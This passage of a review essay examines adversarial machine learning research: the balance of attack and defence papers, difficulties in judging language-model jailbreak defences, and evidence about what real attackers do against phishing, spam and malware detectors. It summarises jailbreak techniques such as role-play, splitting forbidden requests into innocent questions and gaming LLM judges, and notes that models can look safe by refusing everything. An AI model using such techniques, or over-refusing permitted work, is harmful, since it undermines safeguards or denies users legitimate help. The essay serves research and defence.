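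Eykholt and colleagues say that reviewers are much easier on attack papers than on defence papers. Their main example is a 2023 USENIX Security paper about a hospital system that flags suspicious access to patient records. The paper assumes that the attacker is a doctor or nurse with full access to the detection model. In one version, the attacker knows only part of the access log, apparently 30 per cent, or about 24,700 requests in a week. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe only 140 requests a week. This is probably too low, because one patient can generate several requests and the doctor may also see colleagues' requests, but the gap is still very large. They call the paper representative, though one example can't establish how reviewers treat attack papers in general.

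The counts exclude rejected papers, so they can't be used to distinguish what reviewers prefer from what researchers submit. The difference between conferences may reflect their traditions. Security researchers have long earned recognition by finding flaws, while machine-learning researchers usually try to improve a model's score. Comparing acceptance rates for attack and defence papers at the same conference would be a better test of reviewer bias.

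Eykholt's team and Carlini disagree about how strict reviewers are, but both want reviewers to be more open to modest defences. Carlini says conferences reject good papers on defences against a limited kind of attacker, because reviewers want excellent results against every kind. He thinks papers that promise such results are almost always wrong, so the demand favours the least reliable claims.

### Does the field need more attacks first?

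An excess of attack papers isn't necessarily a problem. Zhang considers the argument that researchers must learn how systems fail before they can protect them, and that defences built too early may give false confidence. Attack research can also show that a danger is smaller than people thought. Zhang cites Du and colleagues, who found this for some attacks on federated learning, in which several parties train a model without pooling their data.

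Zhang argues that researchers have already studied some subjects for years, including adversarial examples, so another attack there may be worth less than a better defence. In Zhang's sample, attack papers pulled ahead around 2016 and the gap widened from 2017 to 2022, with the largest difference in 2021. This suggests that attacks don't dominate only because the field was young, since the gap should then have narrowed as it matured.

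This argument works well for subjects that have stayed the same, but new kinds of model kept appearing during those years, and each needed some mapping of its own. The apparent narrowing after 2022 isn't conclusive either, because SoKs have had less time to cite recent papers.

Counting papers also undervalues attacks that test defences. Under Zhang's rules, a paper that breaks nine defences would normally count as one attack, although it may save defenders years of work on ideas that fail. Benchmarks that compare defences count as neither attacks nor defences. The best ratio is not obviously 1 to 1, and Zhang doesn't claim it is.

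Zhang gives more weight to another objection, that the main shortage may be of people who turn existing defences into usable products. Protecting a chip against someone who measures its physical signals, for instance, may require new hardware. Zhang accepts that more papers alone won't solve this, but argues that private engineering leaves other researchers with nothing to examine or build on.

### Language models make defences harder to judge

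Rando and colleagues argue that, with language models, researchers struggle even to define a working defence. A jailbreak succeeds if the answer is harmful, but "harmful" has no formal definition. People without specialist knowledge may be unable to tell whether instructions for building a bomb would work. It is also unclear which attacks should count. If a user supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but the user has learned nothing.

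Defenders of language models also lack the strong, standard automatic attacks that defenders of image models can train against. Rando and colleagues report that human-written attacks on language models still beat automatic ones, often by using role-play or long conversations. Without a perturbation budget, there is also no equivalent of a certificate for all changes up to ε.

The scores are also less reliable. Researchers often use another language model as a judge, and many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence that filters outputs much as the judge does can score almost perfectly while letting through the harmful answers that both miss. A model can also look safe by refusing everything, so researchers have to measure its usefulness as well. Companies also change their models without announcing it, which makes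 results harder to compare.

An attacker can show success by printing one alarming answer from a model, while a defender has trouble stating what the defence prevents. This difference should favour attack papers, but Zhang's figures give mixed support. Four surveys of language models together list 156 attack papers and 86 defence papers, a ratio of 1.81 to 1, but an SoK on guardrails against jailbreaks cites 35 attacks and 58 defences.

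No published paper seems to have answered Rando and colleagues directly, but they discuss several objections themselves. One is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a model should never output instructions for making explosives, whereas a classifier must still label real pictures of cats "cat". They reply that a user can split a forbidden request into innocent-looking questions, so it is still hard to define what the model must never output.

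Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average, but say that resistance to the most determined attackers has barely improved. The distinction is fair, but their title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, overstates their argument, because a company whose users mostly try simple attacks still benefits when fewer of them succeed.

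They recommend that authors state whether a paper investigates a real security problem or tries to improve scientific understanding, and that reviewers judge it by that purpose. An attack on a real product can be valuable even if nobody can define "harmful" exactly. For scientific work, they prefer narrow problems with clear rules. They mention one, which few researchers have taken up, where the attacker may only add a prefix of fixed length. A defence could then claim to stop only those attacks, and reviewers would have a definite claim to check.

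## Did researchers study the attacks that occur in practice?

Researchers mostly did not study the attacks that occur in practice. The attackers whom companies have caught rely on crude, visible changes and guesswork, while most papers on images study tiny changes computed from a model's gradients. But few victims publish records of attacks, so we know more about what some attackers do than about how common each method is.

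### Attackers who don't need to be subtle

Most papers on defences assume that the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found this rule in well over fifty papers and asked who would have to obey it. They sorted attackers by what an altered input has to preserve, and looked for a realistic example of each type:

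| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| An input nobody can tell from the original | None found |
| The content of a given input | Illegally streaming a boxing match |
| An input that looks genuine | Wearing a disguise to pass face recognition and human guards |
| A message or function the attacker chooses | Spam, malware |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

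Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with the result. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable change can help an attacker, for instance by delaying discovery. But an attacker who fails with a subtle change can try a bigger one.

They apply the same reasoning to a common example in the literature, a slightly altered stop sign that makes a self-driving car crash. The attacker could instead cover the sign or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Designers of self-driving cars already have to allow for missing signs, since the wind can blow them down.

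Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model will make an ordinary mistake. Adversarial training can make this attack easier, since it lowered the accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network on unaltered images from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent. An attacker who submits ten random pictures and needs only one error would succeed about 39 per cent of the time against the ordinary network and 74 per cent against the adversarially trained one.

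The paper includes an objection to this part from Goodfellow, who co-wrote it. He argues that the number of errors matters less to security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. A gradient attack finds such errors reliably, whereas the test set attack depends on luck. His objection is strongest when the attacker needs a particular input to get through.

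### Guessing instead of computing gradients

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, start from the premises that attackers face a whole system, of which the model is only one part, and that they prefer the easiest method that works.

Facebook's defence against spam illustrates the first premise. It checks for automated behaviour, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual patterns of activity, and finally for prohibited content. The classifiers that researchers usually attack belong to the last layer. Blocked spammers don't learn which layer blocked them, and the checks for automation stop attacks that send many queries in a short time. One of the paper's authors worked at Meta, which owns Facebook, and its description of the defence doesn't include how often spammers get through.

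To find out what attackers do, Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. "Evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" six. This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a news report about a fraud is unlikely to use either term.

The researchers then examined phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. A security company's image-based detector had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain in July 2022. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples. Of the 100 pages, 25 changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred its logo and 20 cropped it, and some combined several tricks. None of these tricks requires computing a gradient, and phishers have used similar methods for decades.

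This is the paper's best evidence, but the sample contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. A highly successful adversarial example would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the page would never have reached the researchers. They also acknowledge that they can't tell for certain how an attacker produced a page. Apruzzese and colleagues were more cautious on a 2023 poster about the work than in the paper's title. They wrote that real attackers may compute gradients, but that nobody can prove it yet.

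A phishing contest in 2021 provided evidence about cost. Contestants had to alter ten pages so that they looked the same but evaded seven detectors. Four teams managed it:

| Place | Queries | Day of last submission |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | 41 |
| 3rd | 608 | 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | 42 |

Academic papers often judge the effort an attack takes by its number of queries, which leaves out human labour. The contest's winners were two people who finished on day 42, while one person had taken third place by day 12. The winners therefore put in up to seven times as much labour, and perhaps less, because they didn't necessarily work throughout the contest. (Apruzzese and colleagues say eight times, which doesn't match their own figures.)

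### What the papers tested

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. About 63 per cent of the papers reported tests on images, and only 5 per cent covered malware, phishing or network intrusion. One in five included experiments on a real system. More than a quarter did not mention costs, and according to the slides for a talk on the paper, only three gave a cost in money.

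The published threat models were often unclear. One paper's "white-box" attacker knew the model but not its training data, which was how another paper defined "grey-box". But Apruzzese and colleagues also saw more papers with realistic limits on the attacker. In one, the attacker has to disguise network traffic as it is sent, without knowing what traffic will follow.

The review excludes machine-learning conferences, where many papers on small perturbations appear, so its percentages don't describe the whole field. Apruzzese and colleagues stress that each paper may be sound on its own terms, but they argue that together the papers leave blind spots because most study a single model and overlook the larger system around it.

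### Changing features and changing programs

An attack on a malware detector can succeed in an experiment but be impossible in practice. Suppose a detector adds 0.5 for each suspicious function that a program uses, subtracts 0.1 for each harmless one and blocks any program that scores above 1. A malicious program with four suspicious functions and no harmless ones scores 2, so the detector blocks it.

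A researcher who edits only the counts can reduce the number of functions from four to one, which lowers the score to 0.5. But if the program needs all four functions, no working file has those counts. The attacker can instead add 11 harmless functions that never run, which lowers the score to 0.9. If the experiment allows at most five changes, the impossible attack counts as a success, and the attack that works is excluded because it takes 11.

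*Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) explains that an attacker can still use gradients to choose which features to change, as long as those changes can be made in the actual file. Biggio and colleagues met this condition in 2013 by only adding keywords to PDF files.

In a 2020 contest, attackers had to get 50 malicious Windows programs past a set of detectors while keeping the programs working. The best defence stopped 77 per cent of all the programs that contestants submitted, but the winning attackers got all 50 of theirs past every detector. They did this mainly by hiding each malicious program inside another program.

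In a 2022 exchange with Biggio, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said adversarial examples were not his priority because computing one takes little effort. The hard part, he said, is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no recognisable pattern in common. Biggio replied that his research had never tried to defeat a complete antivirus product, only to show that some designs were much less secure than others. Apruzzese and colleagues, who reprint the exchange, think both were right about different attackers. Companies worry about large-scale attacks, while researchers often imagine a single careful opponent.

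### What companies report

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. Each chose the attack that would affect it most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose theft of the model, and only two chose adversarial examples. The published votes add up to 29, not 28. None chose physical adversarial examples, perhaps because few of the organisations had products such as cars or drones.

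These answers reflect people's worries, and many of those interviewed knew little about the subject. Only five organisations said they had a working knowledge of it. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the right tools to protect their models, although the paper's introduction puts the figure at 25 of 28.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners and asked whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. They found that evasion and poisoning do happen, but concluded that these attacks are less common than ordinary security problems such as stolen access. Practitioners who dismissed an attack often said that the way they used their model made the attack infeasible.

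The survey is better evidence than the interviews on whether attacks occur, but it isn't a reliable measure of how often they do. Grosse and colleagues recruited people through their own contacts and online groups, and only 29 per cent of respondents said they knew about adversarial machine learning. Respondents also confused attacks with accidental failures, so some of the reported incidents may not have been attacks.

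More recent work hasn't settled how often attacks happen. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) says that attacks are much more frequent than many practitioners realise, and that researchers study different threats from those practitioners encounter. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) describes new interviews with professionals about awareness and company policy, but these can't show how many attacks take place.

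### Attacks and demonstrations

Collections of "real-world" cases often include work by researchers. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) counts a case as real only if someone acted maliciously against an organisation and against its wishes. It applies this test mainly to cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and finds that many fail. Sometimes academics had attacked a real product, but it was unclear why a criminal would want to.

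The same distinction helps to sort the better-known examples:

| Target | Attacker | Method | In the wild? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright filters | People sharing pirated video | Cropping, filming a screen | Yes |
| Phishing detector | Criminals | Blurred, cropped or missing logos | Yes |
| Spam filters | Spammers | Misspelled words, text inside images | Yes |
| Phishing and malware detectors | Contestants | Expert editing of pages and programs | No |
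| Face recognition, road signs | Researchers | Printed spectacle frames, stickers | No |

None of the real attackers had to limit how much they changed an image's pixels, although spammers had to keep their messages readable. A phishing page also has to convince its victim after it gets past the detector, so Yuan, Hao and colleagues, in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, studied how users see such pages.

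*Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), based on 15 interviews, adds evidence of partly automated fraud against machine-learning systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), relying on earlier work by Apruzzese and others, reports that there is still no confirmed case of a criminal using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. This claim also supports the paper's argument against expensive defences, which is a reason for the paper to emphasise it.

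### How researchers defend the work

Carlini and colleagues argued that small perturbations are a minimum test that a secure model should pass. This justifies using them to expose weak models, but passing the test proves little about a model's security. For example, Gilmer and colleagues attacked the digit-recognition network that Mądry's team had trained to resist small changes. They altered only the background, with no limit on the size of the changes, and left the digit readable. The network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the network, typically within six attempts.

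Others defend worst-case analysis because designers have to prepare before attackers arrive. Apruzzese and colleagues agree that researchers should study attackers with perfect knowledge, and some attackers can come close to having it when a company publishes its code. Attackers who use crude methods today may also use better ones later. This defence answers the complaint about gradients better than the complaint about tiny changes. The standard test lets the attacker know everything about the model but change almost nothing in the input, so it isn't the worst case for a system whose real attackers can change whatever they like.

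Attackers may not need gradients to use the research, either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that they could run a similar attack by trying random changes and keeping the best. Square Attack already does this for images. But a random search usually needs many queries, which a system like Facebook's may block.

The research may also be worth doing even if nobody ever attacks. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial changes exploit patterns that people don't notice but that help to classify ordinary pictures. They altered pictures slightly so that a network mislabelled them, then trained a new network on the altered pictures with those wrong labels. The new network still classified many ordinary pictures correctly, so the tiny changes must have carried useful information about the classes.

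Gilmer and colleagues exempt this kind of work from their criticism because its aims are scientific, and Goodfellow adds in a footnote that basic research on small changes may later help security. They object when a paper claims to protect real systems but names no attacker who would have to keep to the limits it sets. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) similarly says that defences built into models have done little for security because their assumptions often fail in real deployments.
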